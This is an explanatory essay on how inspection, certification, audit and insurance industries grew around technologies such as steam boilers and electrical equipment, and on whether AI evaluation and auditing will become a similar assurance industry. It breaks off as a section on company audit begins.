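# How security, compliance, audit and insurance industries form around a new technology, and whether AI evaluation will follow

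## What are trust industries, and what do they sell?

Trust industries are paid to check, certify, protect or insure risky products, or the companies behind them, so that other people can rely on them. They include testing laboratories, inspectors, auditors, certifiers, security firms, compliance consultants and insurers. Some of these trades are old. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces voluntary grading in American industry to 1848, when the Chicago Board of Trade began to grade wheat. Companies and non-profit institutes now offer similar services for artificial intelligence (AI) under the general name of assurance, meaning work that gives outsiders justified confidence in a claim about a product or company.

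### The buyer's problem

Trust industries begin where buyers know less than sellers about what is being sold. Economists call this information asymmetry. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) worked out its consequences for used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Owners learn a car's quality by driving it, but buyers cannot tell good cars from bad, so both sell at the same price. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them.

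Suppose, for example, that half the makers of some industrial machine build it carefully and half do not. A careful machine costs $7,000 to make and is worth $10,000 to a buyer. A careless one costs almost nothing to make and is worth $2,000. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average value, $6,000. The careful makers would lose $1,000 on every sale, so they stop producing, and only careless machines remain, at $2,000 each. Akerlof wrote that the bad tend to "drive out" the good.

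In Akerlof's own, harsher example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them. The average quality on sale is therefore *p*/2, and a buyer values the average car at three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price. No car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

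If an inspector can tell the machines apart, the careful maker can sell a certified machine for $10,000 and will pay up to $3,000 for the certificate, the difference between that price and the production cost. The careless maker will pay nothing, because an honest inspection would show that its machine is bad. Buyers therefore learn to treat a machine without a certificate as a bad one. This is essentially the model in Stahl and Strausz's *Certification and Market Transparency* (2017). It also implies that a certifier with no competitors would charge the whole $3,000.

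Their certifier always reveals the truth, but sellers will pay less for a certificate if the test is less accurate. Suppose the test passes every carefully made machine and half of the careless ones. Careless makers will now apply too, since they may pass. Two thirds of the certified machines will then be good, so buyers will pay about $7,333 for one, which leaves the careful maker only $333 to spend on a certificate. If the test passes more than six in ten careless machines, certified machines will sell for less than $7,000 and the careful makers will still leave the market.

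When there are many grades of quality, certification spreads from the best sellers downwards. The best sellers gain most by leaving the pool of uncertified sellers. Their departure lowers the average quality of those who remain, which gives the next best a reason to follow. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, describes the process as one that "unravels from the top down". If it always ran to the end, no law would need to force sellers to disclose quality. Dranove and Jin surveyed the evidence from health care, education and finance and found that the process often stops partway.

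Buyers have other protections, such as the guarantees, brand names and licences for skilled trades that Akerlof lists. They can also learn from experience, but Dranove and Jin point out that this helps little when people rarely buy something or can't easily trace a failure to a defect. A hospital patient who does badly, for example, may never know whether the staff were at fault.

Buyers can learn something even from a missing certificate if sellers order the inspections, but not if buyers order them. Stahl and Strausz show that when buyers order inspections, a profit-seeking certifier would set its fee to keep buyers as uncertain as possible, because uncertain buyers order more inspections. Their model leaves out bribery and pressure on the certifier, which are the usual concerns about letting sellers pay.

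### The services

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes gathering evidence from making a statement based on it. *Testing* gathers evidence by a set procedure. A laboratory might put a length of water pipe under pressure and report what it withstood, leaving others to decide whether that is good enough. In an *inspection*, someone examines a design, product or installation and decides, often by professional judgement, whether it meets requirements. The finding generally covers only the items examined or the batch they came from. An *audit* is an independent, documented examination of records and other facts against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion.

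*Certification* is a formal statement by an independent body that a product or company meets a published standard. It covers only what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but ignores the heating element, and so cannot give confidence in the pot. The body that writes a standard need not be the one that certifies against it. ISO, the international standards organisation, issues no certificates, and its *Conformity assessment* directs companies that want one to outside bodies. In *accreditation*, a further body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent.

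The remaining services do more than report. *Security* firms look for weaknesses in a client's defences, help fix them and watch for intruders. *Compliance* firms help a client comply with a law, a standard or a customer's demands, and gather proof that it has done so. *Insurers* charge a premium and promise to pay for a specified kind of loss.

| Service | Who usually pays | Who relies on the result | What the provider loses if it is wrong |
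|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The company under threat | That company and its customers | The client, and its standing in the trade |
| Inspection and testing | The maker; sometimes a buyer, insurer or government | Buyers, certifiers, regulators | Repeat business, perhaps its accreditation |
| Audit | The company under audit | Investors, lenders, customers, regulators | Reputation, and damages or penalties where the law allows them |
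| Certification | The maker | Buyers and regulators | The value of its mark, perhaps its accreditation |
| Compliance | The company that must meet the rule | Its managers, and later its auditor | The client, who usually bears any fine |
| Insurance | The policyholder | The policyholder, its lenders, people it may harm | The money it pays in claims |

Insurance differs from the other industries in the last column. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses money, which is why nineteenth-century steam boiler insurers sent out their own inspectors. A certifier suffers for the same mistake only if someone traces the failure back to the certificate and holds it against the certifier.

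Insurers also have a lemons problem, but in their case the buyer often knows more than the seller. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance in the 1960s. As the premium rises, healthy people drop out, those who stay are increasingly sure that they will need treatment, and there may be no premium at which an insurer can break even. In a 1956 survey that Akerlof cites, 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, against 31 per cent of those over 65. Insurers call this problem adverse selection. It differs from moral hazard, which is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss.

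### Who does the checking

The same test can carry very different weight depending on who runs it. Carnahan and Phelps use the international standards' terms for the three possibilities. A supplier performs a first-party check on its own product. A second party has an interest as a user, as when a bank sends its own engineers to examine a software supplier. A third party is independent of both the supplier and the user.

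Self-assessment is often good enough. Carnahan and Phelps consider a supplier's own declaration suitable where a defect would do little harm, where the law punishes false declarations, or where somebody can remove bad products from the market. For children's products, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing and backs this requirement with penalties and recalls. In second-party checks, customers do the checking themselves and are attentive, but each must repeat the work, and small customers cannot afford it. A third party can do the work once for all customers, provided that they trust its findings.

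### Testing a model and auditing its maker

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, usually focused on the model, the trained program at its core. Testers give the model a set of tasks, often many times, and score the results. Some tasks test what the model can do, such as finding an exploitable flaw in software. Others test what it tends to do, such as whether it misleads its user. In a third kind of test, the testers act as attackers and try to persuade the model to do what its maker's safeguards are meant to prevent. Like the water pipe test, all of these produce data, and someone must still decide whether the data are good enough.

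An audit of the company covers more than a test of its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such audits for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would interview staff and see material that the public does not, including the model's internals and records of training and management decisions. They would need this access because even the best evaluation of a released model would miss much of the risk. A thief may copy the model from a badly guarded server, the developer may use a dangerous model in-house and never release it, or managers may press the safety team to sign off early to meet a launch date. According to the paper, at the end of 2025 nobody yet carried out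 audits of this depth as a regular practice, and most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

A certificate also requires a published standard, and the standards for AI are new. One of them, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A certificate for a management system is worth having, but it does not show what a particular model can do. UKAS, the British accreditation service, lists seven certification bodies as close to completing its accreditation project for AI and another 12 at earlier stages.

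The terms for this work have no settled definitions. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a review that looks for faults in a system's results once it is in use, and "assurance" for constructive work that also covers how people built the system. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for reviews of both process and results. Definitions of "third party" also differ. Kim and colleagues require only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, whereas the international standards also require independence from its users. A customer who hears that a supplier has had an "AI audit" should therefore ask what the auditor examined, against which criteria, and on whose behalf.

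Potential users of such evidence want different things from it. A business customer, or deployer, wants to know whether the system will work in its own setting, and would rather not investigate every supplier itself. An investor wants to know whether an accident or lawsuit could bankrupt the company. Insurers need figures to set premiums. Governments' pressing concerns include weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models, which an ordinary customer may never think about. Members of the public seem to want a quick way to judge technology. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a survey by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, draws on focus groups with 35 people. Participants judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks, and did not always want to understand the checking behind them.

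Demand of this kind has begun to appear. The trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors require assurance evidence, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing teams have started to write AI governance into contracts. techUK gives no figures, and it is an interested party because it represents the technology industry and has a role in the government's assurance programme.

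### Two answers

Will AI evaluation become an ordinary assurance industry, with paying customers, agreed standards and providers who suffer when they are wrong?

One view is that AI evaluation will follow, because AI has the lemons problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that a responsible developer bears the cost of safety work, while a careless one can make much the same claims and spend less. Credible audits would let responsible developers prove the difference and win customers. Kim and colleagues expect trained, independent professionals to work to common standards, as in older assurance trades. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose that insurers, auditors, purchasing departments and investors reinforce one another to make unsafe AI more expensive, though they do not think markets alone can protect society.

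Most of the British AI assurance market is not yet independent checking. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) values the market at £1.01 billion in 2024, with 524 firms, and projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down. DSIT classes 225 of those firms as AI developers, 182 as diversified firms and 33 as companies that use AI and do their assurance in-house. Only 84 specialise in assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, and they contribute about £0.36 billion. The market sells advice and training as well as tests.

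The other answer is that AI lacks the features that made the earlier industries work. A boiler changes little between inspections, but a developer can alter a model at any time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. The UK government acknowledges that the quality of the AI assurance now on sale is unclear, technical standards are still developing, and assessors struggle to get the information they need. Insurers face losses that are new, poorly measured and possibly catastrophic. Many policyholders could also suffer losses at the same time, because companies in many industries build on the same few models and, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues note, one fault could spread through all of them.

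Time and money may remove some of these obstacles, as they usually do for young standards. Two are more fundamental, and the machine example illustrates both. The careful maker paid for a certificate because the test could tell good machines from bad ones, and it is uncertain how far any current test can do that for frontier models. The buyer paid extra for a safe machine because a bad one would have harmed the buyer. If an AI system harms strangers instead, neither the developer nor its customer has the same reason to pay for a check, unless a court, an insurer or a government gives them one.

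## How did inspection and insurance form around the steam boiler?

Steam boilers often harmed people who had no part in buying or running them. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes evidence to Parliament about a boiler that burst at a bobbin factory beside a school, bringing the factory down on the playground and killing eight children. British owners faced little legal risk after such an accident, and Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* notes that Parliament set no safety rules for factory boilers until 1902. Yet from the 1850s a growing number of owners paid private engineers to inspect their boilers, and several specialist insurers profited from this work.

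### Explosions and inquests

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early nineteenth century Richard Trevithick and other engineers raised the pressure above 30 pounds, which saved coal but put far more strain on the metal. By the 1840s Britain had thousands of these high-pressure boilers, many of them used by people who did not understand them. Some attendants put bricks on the safety valve, the device that lets steam out before the pressure becomes dangerous. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

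Bartrip lists 2 recorded boiler explosions in 1800–09, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, when 710 people died. The early figures certainly miss many cases, and the country had far more boilers by the 1860s. Even so, between about 1840 and 1869 deaths rose faster than the horsepower of the engines the boilers powered.

For most of the century, the usual inquiry into a boiler explosion was a coroner's inquest, which took place only if somebody died. Few jurors knew any engineering, and juries almost always found "accidental death". William Fairbairn, a leading engineer, complained that owners often took this verdict "as a licence for a repetition of neglect". In about 1880, an explosion at Batley in Yorkshire killed 16 people. The owner had bought the boiler second-hand, worked it for 25 years and put a large stone on the safety valve, but the jury still called it an accident. According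 to an MP's account in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary then ordered a scientific inquiry, and a court later sent the owner to prison for 12 months for manslaughter.

That outcome was unusual. Injured workers could seldom afford to sue, and for much of the century they could not claim against an employer if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the injury. In 1871 an engineer told Parliament that he knew of no boiler owner who had been sued under the 1846 Act, which allowed the families of people killed in accidents to claim damages.

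### An association that refused to insure

Manchester's manufacturers also worried that Parliament would regulate factory boilers next, since it had ordered textile mills to fence their machinery in 1844 and had begun to regulate boilers on passenger steamships in the early 1850s. Bartrip suspects that they exaggerated the threat. In 1854 Fairbairn began to recruit manufacturers to a voluntary scheme, and he said openly that one reason for it was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". He and his colleagues sent out 635 invitations, and 271 steam users had enrolled by January 1855, when they formally set up the body later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association.

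Firms within 35 miles of Manchester could join for £2 and then paid 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. An engineer visited five times a year, reported on the boiler's condition and suggested ways to burn less coal. He could only advise, and the rules left responsibility for the boiler with its owner.

The association refused on principle to pay if an inspected boiler burst. Fairbairn objected to insurance because of moral hazard, and his committee wrote that it would encourage carelessness, which ought to be "punished rather than rewarded".

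Most boiler owners did not join the association. According to Fressoz, it had fewer than 2,000 boilers under its care in the 1860s, and the number had stopped growing. Its refusal to insure boilers was a large part of the reason. An owner who paid the 30 shillings still bore the whole cost of an explosion, and the association risked embarrassment but no money if an inspector overlooked a cracked plate. Its chief engineer, Robert Longridge, left in 1858, according to Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association*. The next year he took the same post at the Steam Boiler Assurance Company, a new company he had set up with a London insurer. It inspected boilers much as the association did, but it also paid out if one exploded. By 1865 it was insuring more than 10,000 boilers at a good profit. Rivals opened in 1862 and 1864, and three more followed by 1882.

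The association relented in 1864 and offered a guarantee that made it financially liable if a boiler it had inspected exploded. Bartrip calls this insurance in all but name.

### What the insurers sold

Customers paid mostly for inspection. Fressoz reports that Longridge's firm, which he calls the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and 3 shillings for insurance. The total of £1 was less than the association's opening price of £1 10s for inspection alone.

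Insurance could be this cheap because explosions were rare. Three shillings a year from each of 10,000 boilers came to £1,500. If two of them exploded, the company could pay £750 for each before it lost money, leaving aside its other costs. Many owners took out a policy for a nominal sum, perhaps £100, just to get the cheap inspection. These small policies weakened insurers' incentive to be careful. The *Bradford Observer* complained in 1879 that a company with so little at stake sometimes did not bother to inspect at all.

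A full programme consisted of five visits a year, one of them internal. On an external visit the engineer could check the gauges and safety valves and look for leaks. For the internal visit the owner had to stop the boiler, let it cool and empty it so that somebody could examine the plates from inside. Marten, chief engineer of an insurer in the Midlands, explains in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* why this was worth the trouble. He feared corrosion most, because nobody can thicken a plate that has worn thin. It often spread out of sight, under brickwork or a covering meant to keep in the heat. In one set of boilers covered with ashes, the tops became dangerously thin in less than two years.

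The usual alternative was the hydraulic test, in which an engineer fills the boiler with water and raises the pressure above its working level. Marten thought this test was good for checking new boilers but poor for checking old ones. Some boilers known to be dangerously corroded had passed it at double their working pressure.

The insurers based a boiler's premium partly on its size but mainly on its age, because they blamed explosions more on wear than on bad design. An owner who put off replacing an old boiler therefore paid more each year.

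Insurers could not force boiler owners to act on their advice. Customers disliked stopping production for inspections, and one insurer told Parliament in 1870 that if they refused, it had to cancel the policy or inspect only the outside of the boiler. It could decline to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler, but the owner could keep running it uninsured, and some did, with disastrous results. An insurer might also hesitate to lose the business. At Redcar in June 1895, eleven boilers exploded together and killed twelve men. The insurer's engineers had repeatedly warned the owners, but the insurer had not withdrawn its cover. In a 1900 debate reported in Hansard, one MP attributed this to fear of losing customers, while another, who knew the insurer, defended its managers and said it was hard to know when to withdraw cover.

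### The French alternative

France began with state standards. In 1823 the government tried to ban high-pressure engines near homes, and industrialists objected. The Academy of Sciences then devised safety rules as a compromise, and by 1828 these included a formula for the thickness of the metal:

*t* = 0.018*d*(*n* − 1) + 3

Here *t* is the minimum thickness in millimetres, *d* the diameter in centimetres and *n* the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed plates at least 10.2 millimetres thick. The rule included a safety factor of ten so that a boiler would still be strong enough after years of wear. The Manchester association recommended a factor of five, and Fairbairn thought the quality of the metal mattered more than its thickness.

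State mining engineers enforced the French rules by inspecting only the outside of boilers, once a year. They mainly checked that the compulsory safety devices were in place, whereas the British insurers' inspectors tracked corrosion and proposed repairs. Fressoz concludes that the insurers did the same job with greater resources. In the 1860s, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both countries, compared with about 2 in every 10,000 among British boilers that insurers inspected.

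He also gives rates for four countries in 1882–92:

| Country | Explosions a year per 10,000 boilers | Deaths a year per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

This table is a poor way to compare standards with insurance, because by then the two systems had converged. France dropped the thickness rule and the annual state inspection in 1865. French owners began to form associations on the Manchester model, and a decree of 1880 required a yearly examination, inside and out, without specifying who should do it. The British explosion figure is also doubtful, because it may include burst steam pipes. The official returns counted these as boiler explosions, and the British death rate matches those returns if the country had about 120,000 boilers, which suggests that the whole row comes from them.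 Deaths are therefore a better guide than explosions, and Britain's death rate was about half of France's.

### Did the inspections prevent explosions?

Fressoz credits the insurers' inspectors with lowering the British explosion rate from the 1870s. But Bartrip judges that private inspection was "never effective in controlling explosions", because it was voluntary and covered fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870.

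Nobody knew how many boilers Britain had, which makes it hard to compare the explosion rate for insured boilers with the national rate. Britain recorded an average of 48 explosions a year in the 1860s. If there were 80,000 boilers, which is close to the insurers' own estimates, the national rate was 6 explosions per 10,000 boilers a year. Witnesses before the parliamentary committee of 1870 put the number of boilers between 100,000 and 200,000. At 200,000, the national rate would have been 2.4 per 10,000, only slightly higher than the rate for insured boilers.

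Better evidence comes from the 1900 debate, in which Alfred Emmott, an MP and a director of a boiler insurer, said that about seven inspected boilers exploded each year, compared with 21 or more uninspected ones. He assumed that inspectors covered half of the country's 150,000 boilers, although he believed the true share was higher. On his assumption, the yearly rates were 0.9 explosions per 10,000 inspected boilers and 2.8 per 10,000 uninspected ones, so an uninspected boiler was three times as likely to explode.

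This does not prove that inspection made the difference. A witness in 1870 suggested that the firms that paid for inspection already kept their boilers in good order. According to Emmott, the insurers also "very largely" turned bad boilers away. A company that refused every dangerous boiler and repaired none would still have an excellent record, and the boilers it rejected would raise the explosion rate among the uninsured. Emmott attributed five of the seven explosions among inspected boilers to mistakes by attendants, which no inspection could have prevented. If uninspected boilers also had far more explosions of that kind, their owners were less careful, but he did not break down the causes for those boilers.

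The national trend is also useful evidence, because moving the safest boilers into the inspected group cannot reduce the national total. According to the insurers' figures that Emmott quoted, explosions of steam-generating boilers fell from 56 a year in 1866–75 to 28 a year in 1888–97. The number of boilers rose over the same period, perhaps from 90,000 to 150,000, so the explosion rate fell by about 70 per cent. The share under inspection grew from less than a fifth to about three fifths. If inspection accounted for the whole gap between 6 explosions per 10,000 uninspected boilers and 2 per 10,000 inspected ones, its spread would have cut the national rate from 5.2 to 3.6, or by about 30 per cent. On these rough totals, more than half of the improvement came from other causes.

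Bartrip lists several possible reasons why boilers became safer. Mild steel began to replace wrought iron in 1865, and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. Managers and workers may have become more careful, and an Act of 1880 made employers liable for more injuries to their workers. American steamboats also became safer before any effective inspection law. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi found in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that explosions per passenger-mile and crew-mile fell by more than 90% between 1825 and 1851. A strict federal law of 1852 then reduced them further.

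Four days after the Redcar explosion, James Bryce, the President of the Board of Trade, told the Commons that about one boiler in 2,000 still exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. This seems to contradict the account of improving boiler safety. But according to Hansard, he had "no certain information" about the number of boilers and assumed 150,000 to 200,000. His rate implies 75 to 100 explosions a year, about three times the insurers' figure.

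Most of the discrepancy probably comes from a change in reporting. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1882* (Irish Statute Book) required owners to report every explosion to the Board of Trade within 24 hours, whether or not anyone died. It also defined a boiler broadly enough to include any closed vessel "into which steam is admitted" for heating and similar purposes. Emmott said that the official figures included steam pipes and stop valves, that owners had failed to report many cases in the first years, and that church hot-water boilers added more than 20 explosions in a hard winter. The *Boiler Explosions Act 1890* (Irish Statute Book) then extended the law to ships. Emmott had an interest in making the insurers look good, but the death figures support him. Deaths fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to about 30 a year from 1882 to 1899, even under the wider definition.

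The 1882 Act also helped the insurers to find customers. It allowed the Board of Trade to send engineers to investigate an explosion and required it to publish their findings, and the report form included a question about who had last inspected or insured the boiler. Emmott thought that these inquiries had been "of enormous assistance" in persuading owners to have their boilers inspected. The inspection bodies had shaped this policy. In 1869 they lobbied against a bill for compulsory state inspection, and they favoured laws that put responsibility on the owner, who would then want their services. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary still refused in 1877 to require an inquiry into every explosion, and said that nothing would be gained by taking responsibility away from owners. Hugh Mason, who sponsored the 1882 Act, was president of the Manchester association.

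Inspection very probably prevented some explosions, since inspectors found worn plates and many owners replaced them. But the threefold gap between inspected and uninspected boilers overstates the effect of inspection. Private initiative was only part of the reason the British market grew.

### Hartford and the American record

The best-known boiler insurer is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (HSB). According to its own history, it grew out of a club of young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, who met from 1857 to discuss science and everyday life. They thought insurance would give owners a reason to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection. They founded the company in 1866, and by its account "Hartford Standards" soon became the specifications for building and maintaining boilers.

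Its inspectors found real dangers. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, from April 1869, prints the company's report on one month's work. The inspectors examined 332 boilers and found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous. They condemned four boilers, which the owners were replacing. In another case, an inspector tapped a corroded plate and his hammer went through it. According to the report, some places with compulsory annual inspections had boilers in a similar state because the law there required only the hydraulic test.

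Yet the United States had by far the worst record of the four countries, with four times the British explosion rate and twelve times the British death rate. Fressoz concludes that Hartford failed to attract customers and to reduce the risk as inspection had in Europe. The national figures support him on the country as a whole, but they don't measure the safety of the boilers under Hartford's care. There were 2,500 of these in 1869, which was respectable after three years but small for so large a country.

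Distance made the American market harder to serve. The Manchester association had drawn its members from within 35 miles. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for the fiftieth anniversary of boiler insurance in the United States, reports that inspection took about half of all premium income and cost more per boiler in the South and West, where inspectors spent much of their time travelling between small plants. Sawmills, many deep in the forest, had poor machinery and a high accident rate. Hartford charged at least $30 a year for a policy and had no American competitor until 1883.

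By the 1910s the trade was much larger, with thirteen American companies selling boiler insurance. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous. Serious explosions continued as the trade grew, including one in Brockton, Massachusetts, that killed 58 people in 1905.

In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published rules for the construction of stationary boilers, 86 years after France adopted its formula. Insurers usually first saw a boiler after it had been built and sold, when a bad design was expensive to correct. Marten attributed 95 of the 219 British explosions he counted between 1866 and 1870 to faults of construction or repair. Inspectors could find many of these faults, but a construction code gave makers rules for avoiding them. The code also supplied a definite standard of safety. In the British debate of 1900, Emmott had said that inspectors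 would need such a standard if they were to have the power to shut down a boiler, and that the experts had not yet agreed on one.

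## How did electrical testing and company audit become industries?

In 1835, about twenty years before Manchester's manufacturers began to inspect boilers, mill owners in Rhode Island agreed to cover one another's fire losses. Their companies, the factory mutuals, came to treat insurance mainly as a way of preventing loss. William Merrill started Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. It tested switches, fuses and fire doors before installation. Company audit, which protects investors against managers who misreport or misuse their money, developed without insurers' backing.

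### Mill owners who insured one another

Zachariah Allen owned a woollen mill in Providence and had fitted it with fire doors and other safeguards. In 1835, insurers were raising rates for every mill, whatever its record, according to Hagley's *Here's a Vault post for all the savvy shoppers out there*. Allen asked for a lower premium, but his insurer refused, according to *Our history* by FM, the modern successor to the mutual insurers. He then recruited other owners who shared his views on fire, and they formed a mutual company that insured only well-protected factories. *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)* credits this rule with both lower premiums and fewer losses. The owners' former insurers suffered adverse selection, since they lost safer mills and kept riskier ones.

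A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders. Members paid a deposit at the start of each term, and the company used the deposits to pay its losses and expenses, then returned what was left as a dividend. If the money ran out, the company could demand an extra payment from members, which insurers call an assessment. Members signed notes promising to pay up to five times their premium in an emergency.

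*The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) gives the fullest account of the system. Edward Atkinson was president of the Boston Manufacturers Mutual, which began in 1850 with rates about a quarter below those of ordinary insurers. In its first two calendar years, it insured 110 members for $3.3 million and collected $33,320 in premiums, yet it would cover up to $30,000 on a single risk. One burnt mill could have used up nine tenths of those premiums, so members had a direct interest in how the others ran their mills.

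Commercial insurers cared less. The president of a prosperous Boston company, later ruined by the city's great fire of 1872, told Atkinson that the company would insure cotton mills "to burn up at a very low rate", but not against loss by fire at any rate.

Some later accounts make the early mutuals sound stricter than they were. The Insurance Hall of Fame's *Zachariah Allen* describes annual inspections and the installation of every fire protection device then available, but Atkinson remembered the inspections as "desultory". Before 1878, an officer of each company visited about once a year, usually a few weeks before the policy expired. The companies kept no tables of losses and relied on the memories of two men.

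When Atkinson became president in 1878, he cancelled the insurance of mills that could not reach a proper standard and organised quarterly inspections, which the companies soon ran jointly. He also divided the Boston company's risks into ten classes and compared the losses and premiums in each since 1850. Losses came to more than 60 per cent of premiums in one class and only 10 per cent in another. The company raised its rates for the worst classes and made those mills improve their protection.

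The records also showed that broken lanterns were a leading cause of fires, and Atkinson could not find one safe lantern in use in the mills. The mutuals worked with a manufacturer for five years to develop a safe, moderately priced one. Another common cause was oily cotton waste, which could catch fire by itself. The mutuals found that adding one part of mineral oil to two parts of lard oil prevented this.

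A few manufacturers had already installed automatic sprinklers when Atkinson took up the idea in about 1880. Some of his fellow insurers were sceptical, and two were firmly opposed. He believed that without sprinklers, larger mills and faster machines would break the mutual system, and he told his colleagues that sprinklers must become a condition of cover, "cost what it might". Installation took twenty years, with more than half of it done in the first ten. Sprinkler makers also needed the insurers. According to Canutesoft's history of the device, an early promoter named Parmelee spent much of 1881 and 1882 trying to persuade insurance companies of its value, because mill owners would not spend the money without a reasonable return.

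A condition of insurance cover doesn't reduce the risk until the owner has met it. The mutuals suffered their largest single loss at a mill that had sprinklers only in the rooms that held loose fibre. Atkinson's company had renewed the mill's policy on condition that the owners extend the sprinklers to the whole site, but the fire broke out six weeks before the work was due to finish.

By 1900 the mutuals insured about $1 billion of property, up from less than $200 million in 1878, and none of the associated companies had needed an assessment in fifty years. This record does not show how many fires inspection prevented, because the mutuals chose good risks and expelled bad ones, as the boiler insurers did, and Atkinson gives no loss rates for similar mills outside the system. His lantern story is better evidence, because he reports no sizeable loss from a faulty lantern after the new designs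 arrived, and choosing better members would not easily explain that.

The system also depended on owners being able to control the danger. Atkinson thought the system unsafe for crowded city districts, where a careful owner "may have a very dangerous neighbor". He urged cities to install powerful pumps and rooftop hydrants instead, and his company advised on them even for buildings it could not insure.

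### A laboratory for switches and sockets

Electrical parts were small, cheap and numerous. An inspector walking through a mill could not easily tell whether every switch and fuse was sound, so it made more sense to test them before they left the factory.

UL Research Institutes' *Our History* traces the laboratory to the Chicago world's fair of 1893, where Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the wiring. Two organisations of insurers provided the first money. Merrill bought $350 of equipment, set it up on the third floor of a fire insurance patrol station and signed his first test report in March 1894. Insurers had good reason to pay, since they would bear the loss if a bad fitting burned down a building they covered, and one laboratory could serve them all.

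Merrill needed rules to test products against. In 1897 insurers, engineers and other interested trades agreed on the National Electrical Code, a set of requirements for safe wiring and equipment. The National Fire Protection Association, a membership body formed in 1896, later took over the code. The association wrote standards and the laboratory tested products against them, but the two had close ties, and Merrill served the association for six years as secretary and two as president.

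At first UL mostly reported on samples, but in 1905 or 1906 it also began a label service. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* connects the service with the 1903 fire, after which Merrill was apparently struck by how easily people could sell worthless fire protection products. Buyers could not tell these products from good ones, so he gave them a mark to look for.

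*Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 address in which Merrill explained the procedure to the association. A maker submitted a sample, and the laboratory tested it. A council of 22 experts, one of them from the federal government, then decided whether it met the standard. After that, UL inspectors visited the factory, every day if necessary, to examine and test its products. They put labels only on goods that matched the approved sample. In some industries UL also collected products that had been in use for months or years, tested them again and compared their faults.

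Merrill called it a "fallacy" to judge a factory's whole output by tests on one sample. By 1914, 60 per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories, and its inspectors visited about 1,000 factories in roughly 100 industries. Manufacturers had used 40 million labels in the previous year, up from 30 million the year before that and a few thousand when the service began. These figures show that manufacturers wanted the mark, but they don't measure how many fires it prevented.

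In most places a maker could legally sell a switch without the UL label. But cities began to adopt the electrical code as local law, and their inspectors had to decide which equipment to accept. They could test a switch themselves, argue with the builder about it, or look for the label. Insurers had the same choice. A builder who fitted unlabelled switches risked trouble with inspectors and insurers, and a shop that stocked them risked losing the builder's business. So in practice, makers needed the label to sell their switches. By 1914 the effect had reached abroad, and UL had opened a London office to inspect English goods, mainly for export to Canada and the United States. A British trade official in Canada had recommended it.

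Manufacturers gained something as well. Merrill argued that the labels allowed them to compete without being driven to cut quality.

Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' money. *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, reports that testing and service fees from clients supported the organisation, which had sales of $351.5 million in 1997. The label service made it easier to rely on fees, because a manufacturer needs new inspections for as long as it keeps producing. The change also meant that UL's income no longer came from the insurers, who would pay for a fire if UL approved an unsafe product.

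### Shareholders and their auditors in Britain

Investors have a problem like the switch buyer's, because they cannot check a company's own account of its finances. A railway needed far more capital than a few partners could supply, so it raised the money from large numbers of shareholders. Most of them never saw the books, and the directors could make a bad year look good by paying dividends out of capital.

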